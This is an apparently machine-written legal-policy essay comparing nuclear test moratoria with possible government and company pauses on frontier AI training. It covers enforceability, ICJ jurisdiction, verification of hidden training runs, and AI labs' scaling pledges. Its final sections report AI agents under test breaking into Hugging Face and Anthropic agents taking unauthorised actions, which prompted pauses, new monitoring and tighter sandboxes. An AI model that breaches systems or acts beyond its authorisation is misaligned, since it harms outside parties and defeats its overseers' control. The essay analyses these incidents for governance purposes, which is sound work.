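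The early announcements promised only temporary halts. Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, although the Russian foreign ministry now dates it to 1990. The American moratorium began as a nine-month suspension under a 1992 law. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended it for more than a year, on the condition that no other country tested. China tested that October, and Clinton kept the moratorium anyway, much as Eisenhower had done in November 1958. Both presidents continued to refrain from testing after their own conditions had released them, so policy explains at least that part of their restraint better than legal duty does.

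France's first moratorium on nuclear tests began in April 1992 under President François Mitterrand and ended in September 1995, when his successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed testing. New Zealand went back to the International Court of Justice that year but did not invoke Mitterrand's moratorium. That omission is weak evidence about the moratorium's legal status, because only the 1974 judgment gave New Zealand a way to bring France before the Court.

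In 1996 states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories but is not in force, because 44 listed countries must all ratify it first. Nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

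Testing has nevertheless almost stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that countries had held more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. After its 1998 tests, India declared a voluntary moratorium and said it was willing to move towards making it a legal commitment, so it evidently did not think the declaration was already legally binding.

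The moratoria are not the only reason for this record. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. A nuclear test by Russia, China or the United States might breach that duty even if their moratoria are not legally binding. Whether the duty still applies to the United States is disputed, because the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 but the United States never withdrew its signature.

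Russia distinguishes between the treaty and its moratorium. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that revoking the ratification in 2023 had restored the balance between Russia's and the United States' obligations under international law, according to Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). She called the moratorium voluntary.

On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Four days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "non-critical explosions", which test a weapon's other parts without a nuclear detonation (Losey, *Experts*, 2025).

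Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would return to testing, but not to huge explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). He said that it would match what China and Russia were doing, but gave no date. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions. He said that Russian and Chinese testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026).

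These officials based their argument on military parity and did not claim that a Chinese or Russian breach had released the United States from a legal duty. Still, the words "equal basis" resemble a condition that other states also refrain. If the moratorium were binding and depended on that condition, the United States would have to show that it had not been met.

That would be difficult. Yeaw said that a seismic signal recorded on 22 June 2020 came from an explosion at Lop Nur, China's historic test site. China called the American allegations "outright lies". Floyd said that his organisation had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its monitors could detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, considered the available data inconclusive. In the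 association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he pointed out that short-notice inspections, which might help resolve such a dispute, will be possible only once the treaty is in force.

Zakharova said on 24 September 2026 that Russia was still observing its moratorium, but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory carried out real nuclear tests. She called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and said such statements from Washington were a sign that the Americans meant to abandon their international commitments again. This last remark comes close to alleging a legal breach, but she made it while discussing the treaty.

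On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged nuclear-armed states to observe their "voluntary national moratoria" strictly. El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* reports that he said Russia would answer a test with "adequate and proportionate countermeasures". In international law a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's wrong, so the word could imply that an American test would be illegal. Ulyanov was probably using it in its everyday sense, since a state needs no legal excuse to end a voluntary moratorium.

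In mid-November 2026, both moratoria were still in place, but each government had said that it might test if the other did. Cleobury reported in 2024 that many people wanted the five permanent members to renew their moratoria jointly and promise not to be the first to resume testing. Such a promise would probably be more useful now than a general statement of support, but the allegations of secret tests would give each side a reason to say that another state had already resumed.

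### Whether governments treat moratoria as law

| Declaration | Condition or term | How it ended | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, unless the Soviet Union tested; later extended | Expired at the end of 1959; tests resumed in September 1961 | No significant legal complaint |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1959 | Until the Western powers resumed | Resumed in September 1961 without that event | Hypocrisy; "violation" of the moratorium |
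| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | None | A treaty took over in 1975 | None |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985 | Short terms, then until the next American test | Resumed in February 1987 after an American test | None |
| France, nuclear tests, 1992 | Initially for the rest of that year; later extended | Resumed in September 1995 | Lawsuit based on the 1974 judgment |
| North Korea, nuclear and long-range missile tests, 2018 | None | Missile launch in March 2022 | Violation of Security Council resolutions |
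| Russia, intermediate-range missiles, 2019 | Until American missiles appeared | Withdrawn in August 2025 | Russia had never observed it |
| United States, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | None | Still current in November 2024 | None |

Governments have mostly written their moratoria so that they could leave without revoking anything. The United States in 1959, the Soviet Union in 1987 and Russia in 2025 each ended a moratorium by relying on a date or condition it had set itself. These cases are equally consistent with a belief that the promise was binding until then and a belief that it never was.

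The Soviet Union in 1961 and North Korea in 2022 are more informative cases, because neither had reserved the right to end its moratorium for the reasons it later gave. Both governments pointed to their rivals' behaviour without trying to show that it met a legal test for withdrawal, and their critics did not demand that they do so. When critics wanted a legal argument, they turned to a treaty, a judgment or a Security Council resolution.

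States have treated a "moratorium" as a policy that its author can end, and other governments will know this. If a declaration's force depends on what those governments could reasonably understand by it, a court should not treat the word alone as a binding promise. A complainant would need clearer wording, or unusual circumstances like those in which France made its 1974 declarations. None of the declarants in the table said plainly that it was taking on a legal duty.

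The critics' silence about law is only limited evidence that such promises were not binding. They were speaking in 1961, thirteen years before the Court's judgments on the French tests. The United States also wanted to be able to test, and had announced less than two years earlier that it was free to do so. It had little to gain from arguing that public promises about testing were binding, especially as it had no realistic prospect of bringing the Soviet Union before a court.

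Long compliance proves even less about legal duty, because a state may comply out of self-interest. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped, more than any other country, and experts told Losey that a general return to testing would help its rivals catch up. There are also few cases, and the same two nuclear powers made most of the declarations. The Soviet promise not to test lasted two years, until 1961, when the Soviet Union badly wanted to resume testing.

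## Who could enforce a government's pause on AI training

By early December 2026 no government appears to have declared a halt to frontier AI training, and neither of the two leading AI powers shows signs of planning one. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow down. The next day President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium for much the same reason. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) noted that Trump allowed for some guardrails but did not specify them. A day later he called the concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not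 yield to an AI slowdown*.

China criticized a different part of the essay, Amodei's call for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Neither statement rejected a slowdown itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

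Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

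Other governments have asked for rules rather than a halt. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before companies release models, and for UN members to consider a new body that could verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four guardrails on 30 November and wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI next year. The guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse, and none would stop a training run (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

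### Three ways to word a pause

Suppose the foreign minister of a country with several large AI companies announces a new policy at the UN General Assembly and sends the text to every other government. Her office allows her to commit the state, and she has spoken publicly to all states, so whether she has bound her country depends mostly on her words.

The declaration "We intend to proceed cautiously" would almost certainly create no duty, because nobody could say what would violate it. A government that made it could approve the largest training run in history after two extra weeks of safety tests and call that caution.

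"We will permit no training run above 10²⁶ operations before 1 January 2029" is much more likely to bind. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total is a common measure of a run's size. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above this number. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer such thresholds to tests of what a model can do, partly because regulators can act on them before dangerous abilities emerge. A threshold also makes the commitment legally clearer, since a run is either above the number or it isn't. The minister has also given an end date and said what her government "will" do. A court might still call this a statement of policy, since judges have rarely held states to announcements made outside a courtroom, but it would be hard to call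 the wording unclear.

Even a clear numerical limit can be weak, however. A developer could train two models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each without exceeding it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every eight months, a run of 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2028 would achieve what takes almost nine times as many operations today. They suggest having an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. Under a unilateral declaration, only the state that made it can lower the threshold, and other states cannot complain about a run that stays below it.

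If the minister adds "so long as others do the same", her words about her own country's conduct are just as clear, but the duty might never begin. No other government currently forbids training runs of this size, so if "do the same" means forbidding them, the condition fails immediately. If it means that nobody carries out such a run, it would probably fail within weeks, because leading developers have already passed 10²⁶ operations. A court would be reluctant to treat a solemn speech as having no legal effect, but it would have to resolve any real doubt about the scope of the duty in her country's favour. An unconditional declaration would give other states much more to enforce.

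### Which states may complain

Under the International Law Commission's first principle, the "States concerned" may require a declarant to respect its obligation. If the minister had sent her text to a single government, only that government could do so. But she addressed all states, as France did in 1974. France's promise most directly concerned Australia and New Zealand, but other states also took an interest. Fiji applied to intervene in the cases, and Argentina, Fiji and Peru asked to see the pleadings.

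International lawyers call a duty owed to all states together an *obligation erga omnes*, a phrase that covers two different ideas. France's duty was erga omnes because France had made its promise to everybody. In its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, the Court had used the phrase for duties so important that every state has a legal interest in them, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. A limit on training runs does not obviously belong on that list. The Court did not say in 1974 whether Peru, for example, could have sued France over its promise. It has since let Belgium sue Senegal over torture and The Gambia sue Myanmar over genocide without showing any special injury, but in each case both states had joined a treaty containing the duty.

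The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are the best guide to what each complainant may demand. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A state counts as injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, or if the wrongdoer owed the duty to all states and the breach specially affects that state. An injured state may demand an end to the breach, claim reparation and take countermeasures. Any other state may demand an end to the breach if the wrongdoer owed the duty to the international community as a whole, but it may claim reparation only for the benefit of those harmed.

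A rival country that had cancelled its own training programme because of the minister's speech would have a good claim to be specially affected. A country with no AI industry probably would not, unless the new model caused damage there. That country could still demand an end to the training run if a promise addressed to everybody counts as a duty to the international community. The 1974 judgments suggest that it does, but do not settle the question.

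The 2001 articles also treat every party to certain agreements as injured by any breach. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, where each party disarms only because the others do. This rule does not cover the minister's declaration, although an AI race looks like the same situation. It applies to breaches that change the other states' position in performing the duty themselves, and the declaration gave them no duty to perform.

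The government asked for nothing in return when it made the promise, so even a rival that is still training models above the limit may complain of a breach.

### Whether the Court could hear the case

A state with a right to complain can bring a case before the International Court of Justice only if the respondent state consents. The Court held in 1995, in a case about East Timor, that this is true even when the duty is owed to all states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, with changes up to March 2026, shows which states have consented in advance.

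| State | General acceptance of jurisdiction | Limits that could matter in a dispute about training |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China, France, Russia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | None listed | Only a treaty clause or fresh consent would do |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Six months' written warning; no cases from current or former Commonwealth members |
| Canada | Yes | Six months' written warning; no cases from Commonwealth members |
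| Germany | Yes | No disputes about military use of German territory |
| India | Yes | No disputes about domestic matters or national security measures; none with current or former Commonwealth members |
| Japan | Yes | May amend or end its acceptance at once |
| Australia | Yes | No cases from states that accepted jurisdiction less than a year earlier |
| Netherlands | Yes | Almost none |

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, are both in the first row. No treaty limits the size of training runs, so if either country declared a pause and broke it, other states probably could not sue it without its consent. The two countries also could not easily sue anybody else, because accepting the Court's jurisdiction works only between states that have both done so. China could accept it to bring a case, but Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Japan all exclude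 applicants that have accepted it for less than twelve months.

Reciprocity also lets a respondent rely on the applicant's exclusions. If India sued Japan over a training run, Japan could argue that the dispute concerned national security, which India's declaration excludes even though Japan's does not.

A government that wants to sue Britain over AI training must first give it six months' written notice. Britain could use that time to exclude such disputes, because it may end or narrow its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction with immediate effect. It has already excluded claims connected with nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states also take part and accept the Court's jurisdiction.

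A government can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about a single promise. In July 1957, three months after its declaration on the Suez Canal, Egypt accepted jurisdiction over legal disputes arising under one paragraph of that declaration. It has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction over any other disputes.

The UN General Assembly could, without her country's consent, ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether the minister's promise was binding. The opinion would carry weight but bind no one, and getting it would be slow. The Assembly requested an opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025.

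### What is left without a court

The simplest response is a protest, which takes little effort and prevents the declaring state from arguing later that other states accepted the breach. A state can also respond with *retorsion*, an unfriendly act that it was always free to carry out, such as cancelling a summit, refusing visas or ending research cooperation.

An injured state may also take a *countermeasure*, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Under the 2001 articles, it must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first ask the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if its rights would otherwise be lost. It must stop when the other state complies. Countermeasures may never involve force, so bombing a data centre would be unlawful even if a training run there clearly broke the promise.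 Whether uninjured states may take countermeasures is disputed, and the articles leave this open.

The same act can be retorsion or a countermeasure, depending on whether the state is legally bound not to do it. After the September summit, the White House said that the United States and China had reached consensus on more favourable tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times. If this commitment is only political, either government could drop it as retorsion after the other broke a pause, but if it is legally binding, suspending it would have to qualify as a countermeasure. Export controls on chips raise the same issue under trade law, although governments usually defend them on national security grounds. The United States already uses such controls against China, so it has less left to threaten.

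Countermeasures are risky when the original duty is uncertain. If a court or arbitrator later decided that the minister had only described a policy, the state that took countermeasures would itself be in breach. A cautious government would therefore probably rely on retorsion, which is lawful whether or not her declaration was binding, so much of the practical pressure on a declarant would be the same either way.

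Starting to train too, the response most people would expect from a rival, is not a legal sanction if the rival promised nothing. A party to a treaty can often suspend its own duties when another party commits a serious breach. But the rival took on no duties when the minister spoke, so it has none to suspend. It was already free to start a large run the day after she spoke, and her country's breach does not add to that freedom.

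A rival that has made its own unconditional declaration would still be bound by it if the minister's government broke its promise, because the two promises are legally separate. The rival could try to resume training as a countermeasure, but a countermeasure may be directed only against the wrongdoer, and the rival owes its pause to every other state as well. A government that wants to be free to resume training if another government breaks its pause needs to put that condition in its own declaration from the start.

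### When a laboratory's run breaks the state's promise

Private companies do most frontier training, and a state is not normally responsible for what they do. It becomes responsible if a company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own. Funding is not enough. The United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to treat their abuses as American acts without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A research grant or a large government contract for AI services would therefore not make a laboratory's training run an act of the state, but an order from the defence ministry to train a particular model probably would.

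The minister's declaration makes much of this unnecessary, because her promise was about what her government would permit. If an official licenses a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the licence itself breaks the promise. If a company announces such a run and the government does nothing, its inaction is probably a breach too. The Court reasoned similarly about the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. It held that Iran was initially responsible for failing to protect the embassy, and became responsible for the occupation itself once its leaders endorsed it.

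A government that declared a pause would struggle to claim that it lacked the power to intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company complied by disabling them for everyone, as Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. The order stopped the use of existing models, not training, but it shows how quickly a company can respond to a government. In a September post quoted by WYSO, Trump wrote that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

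A secret run is a harder case. If a company hid the run and the government had taken reasonable steps to enforce the limit, the government did not permit it in any ordinary sense, though it would have to stop the run once it found out. If the minister had said "there will be no such run on our territory", she would have guaranteed a result, and even a well-hidden run might have put her country in breach. Her actual words also leave it unclear whether the pledge covers a run by a domestic company on chips rented abroad. A restrictive interpretation would probably exclude that run, because another state controls what happens in the data centre.

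A company's own pause is not a promise by a state. The United States did not order or adopt Anthropic's delay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had told AI companies in September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. If Anthropic restarted early, no other state would have a claim against the United States.

### A run can finish before the hearing

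Suppose a company in the minister's country has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a run that reaches the limit takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With newer chips that perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, it would take less than 12 days.

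In 1973 the Court took 44 days to order interim measures against French nuclear tests after Australia sued. At that pace, an order would come two weeks after the training run ended, even if the complaint was filed the day the run began. The Court can move faster. It ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine sued in 2022, and in 1999 it took one day to order the United States not to execute a German citizen. But France, Russia and the United States all disobeyed. Britain and Canada must get six months' warning before they are sued, so an order against either would come too late anyway.

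A complaint can still be worthwhile after the run has finished. The promise lasts until 2029, so the government must prevent further runs, and it owes reparation for the one it permitted. The preferred form of reparation is to restore the earlier situation as far as possible, so a complainant could argue that the government must delete the model's weights, or at least keep anyone from using them. The government would reply that it had promised not to permit training and had said nothing about keeping a model. I would not expect a court to accept that reply, because it would let a government keep the whole benefit of its breach. However, deletion is very hard to prove when someone may have copied the files.

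Other states therefore have the most influence before a training run starts. Buying chips and building a data centre do not break a promise to pause training, but another government can ask what they are for. It can also use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful measures) without waiting for a breach.

### Whether anyone would know

All of these responses depend on somebody detecting the training run, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, are fairly optimistic. They accept that a small model trained on one computer may never be detected. But they argue that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's best models, and would have to persuade the world that those chips were doing something else, such as serving customers.

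They would also make cheating harder by controlling the supply of chips. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The mirrors in these machines come from a single German firm. The Berkeley academics concede that states would first need a thorough census of existing chips, and that hiding a training run could become easier as training grows more efficient.

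Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is much more sceptical. He argues that inspectors can examine the centrifuges in a nuclear plant but cannot inspect a model in the same way, because the data, algorithms, computing power and talent behind it are spread across the world economy. Each government would have to slow down without being able to confirm that its rivals had done so. He adds that American export controls did not stop China, since the chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei's phones within a year.

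That example shows that a determined state can get around a supply restriction, which is a real problem for the hardwired pause, but not that a state can hide a large training run. The minister promised to limit training runs, not models, so inspectors would look at a data centre and its records. This is more like inspecting a nuclear plant than Amir acknowledges.

However, the optimistic argument does not apply well to her promise, because it concerns much larger runs. At the speed used above, 300,000 chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, 19 times her limit. A cheat who needed only 10²⁶ operations could use 10,000 chips for about 290 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 14 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a data centre. The model might be out of date by the time it was finished, but the run would be much easier to disguise.

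Al Ramiah and colleagues list tools that could narrow the gap, including a global register of chips, checks on who buys them and hardware that enforces a limit on operations. They acknowledge that some of these tools, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready. Most would also need cooperation from many governments, but the minister has acted alone and has not agreed to let anybody inspect her country's data centres.

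A company's own government is much better placed than a foreign one to find a forbidden training run. It can demand the company's electricity bills and computer logs, and it can protect employees who report a violation. Outsiders have the most difficulty when that government is cheating or prefers not to look. International law helps them a little. In 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice refused to presume from the mines' presence alone that Albania knew about them. But because Albania controlled the area, the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, and it concluded that Albania must have known. A state complaining about a training run could likewise point to chip purchases and power use, but it would have to show that the company was not using the chips and power simply to serve its customers.

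## What AI companies have pledged and what became of the pledges

No government has announced a halt to frontier AI training, but the companies doing the training have published promises about it since 2023. Most of these promises are conditional. A company names the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a more dangerous model, and it has to pause only if those safeguards are not ready in time.

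The White House obtained the earliest set of pledges in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Nine more companies had joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release and protect model weights from theft, but none promised to stop training.

### The first promises to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, for instance by becoming able to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to comply with safety procedures.

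A rule against training without certain safeguards requires a pause when they are missing, even if it does so "implicitly". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 document without that word, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause.

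Anthropic released itself from its commitments by amending the policy. It had always reserved the right to do so, and had said it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. Many people still took the policy as a promise that Anthropic could not take back. The company had also left the most important part, the safeguards for ASL-4 and above, largely undefined.

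OpenAI adopted a similar document, its *Preparedness Framework*, within a few months. The 2025 version has two main thresholds, High and Critical. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI will "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", even if it has no plans to release the model. The text does not mention a pause, but if the safeguards were not ready, OpenAI could hardly keep this promise without pausing development.

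OpenAI kept two ways to depart from its safety commitments. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The broadest promise came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more signed later. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and can presumably move them.

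### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised that by the time it developed a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would have defined the tests for recognising a model that needed ASL-4. The aim was to keep the company from reaching one level of danger before it knew how to recognise the next.

Anthropic withdrew that promise on 31 March 2025. In May it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with its new model Claude Opus 4, and critics complained that it had quietly abandoned the commitment just as it was about to matter. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the change and the company's reason for it. Anthropic thought that because dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, it was more sensible to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

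The company's position was reasonable in substance. The same revision did much of what the old promise was meant to do, because it described several capabilities that would call for safeguards beyond ASL-3, including the ability to substantially help a state of moderate means develop weapons of mass destruction. But the old promise set a deadline that an outsider could check, whereas a company can easily keep a promise to reconsider a list without changing anything.

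A second amendment, on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model's weights, from the attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safety filters, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft. That may be right, but Anthropic still lowered the standard in the same month that ASL-3 took effect and the company had to meet it.

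### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and gave up the general promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What remains of the promise to delay is in an appendix, which in the version of July 2026 covers two situations:

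- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

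In a close race against a careless rival, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to do so. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because both commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the "earlier pace" is the one observed before AI contributed much. Steady progress therefore doesn't meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

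A November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Under the clarification above, a comparison with what would have happened without AI does not by itself meet the test, even if the speedup reaches a factor of two.

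### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the day of the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were too ambiguous to do that.

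The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

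Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in September 2023, when it made the promise. The company also conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". A state that gave such a reason for leaving a binding declaration early would probably lose its case, because it had foreseen the change and the change had not yet happened.

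The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He identified Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, as an advocate of the change. Karnofsky thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

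Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change openly and before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. A company that expects to break a promise misleads people by leaving it in place. Still, Anthropic's record is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic says it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and it rewrote the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been expensive, so it remains unknown whether the 2023 policy would have made it pause.

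The third version contains new promises, mostly about disclosure. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and about once a year it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its own procedures. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. The board can change any of this in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish an amended policy by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give the public advance notice. It amended the policy four times between April and July.

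### OpenAI's pause in August

The pauses of 2026 began after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, which disclosed the break-in in July, immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let individual tasks resume as it secured them.

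On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI had already done this when it made the announcement, although the announcement is often described as a promise to stop for two weeks. The only part of the statement that concerned the future was that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold" while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI gave no date for that run and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

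Of the cases on record, OpenAI's pause comes closest to being the result of a written pledge. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and its framework requires safeguards during development at that level. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the measures as keeping an old promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety. However, the hacking of Hugging Face would have given OpenAI strong reasons to stop even without a framework, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed.

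OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still paused when the company made the announcement. But the measures did not hold the model back for long, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within six weeks.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 1 September

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 1 September it disclosed that it too had paused training in some environments, after its agents had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where it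 runs models. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic could pause training in some environments without pausing work on a whole model. But an outsider who heard only the first would have been misled about what Anthropic was doing.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing some new features. Each reassigned team had to meet defined security criteria. That requirement is more specific than most of what either company has published about when a pause ends.

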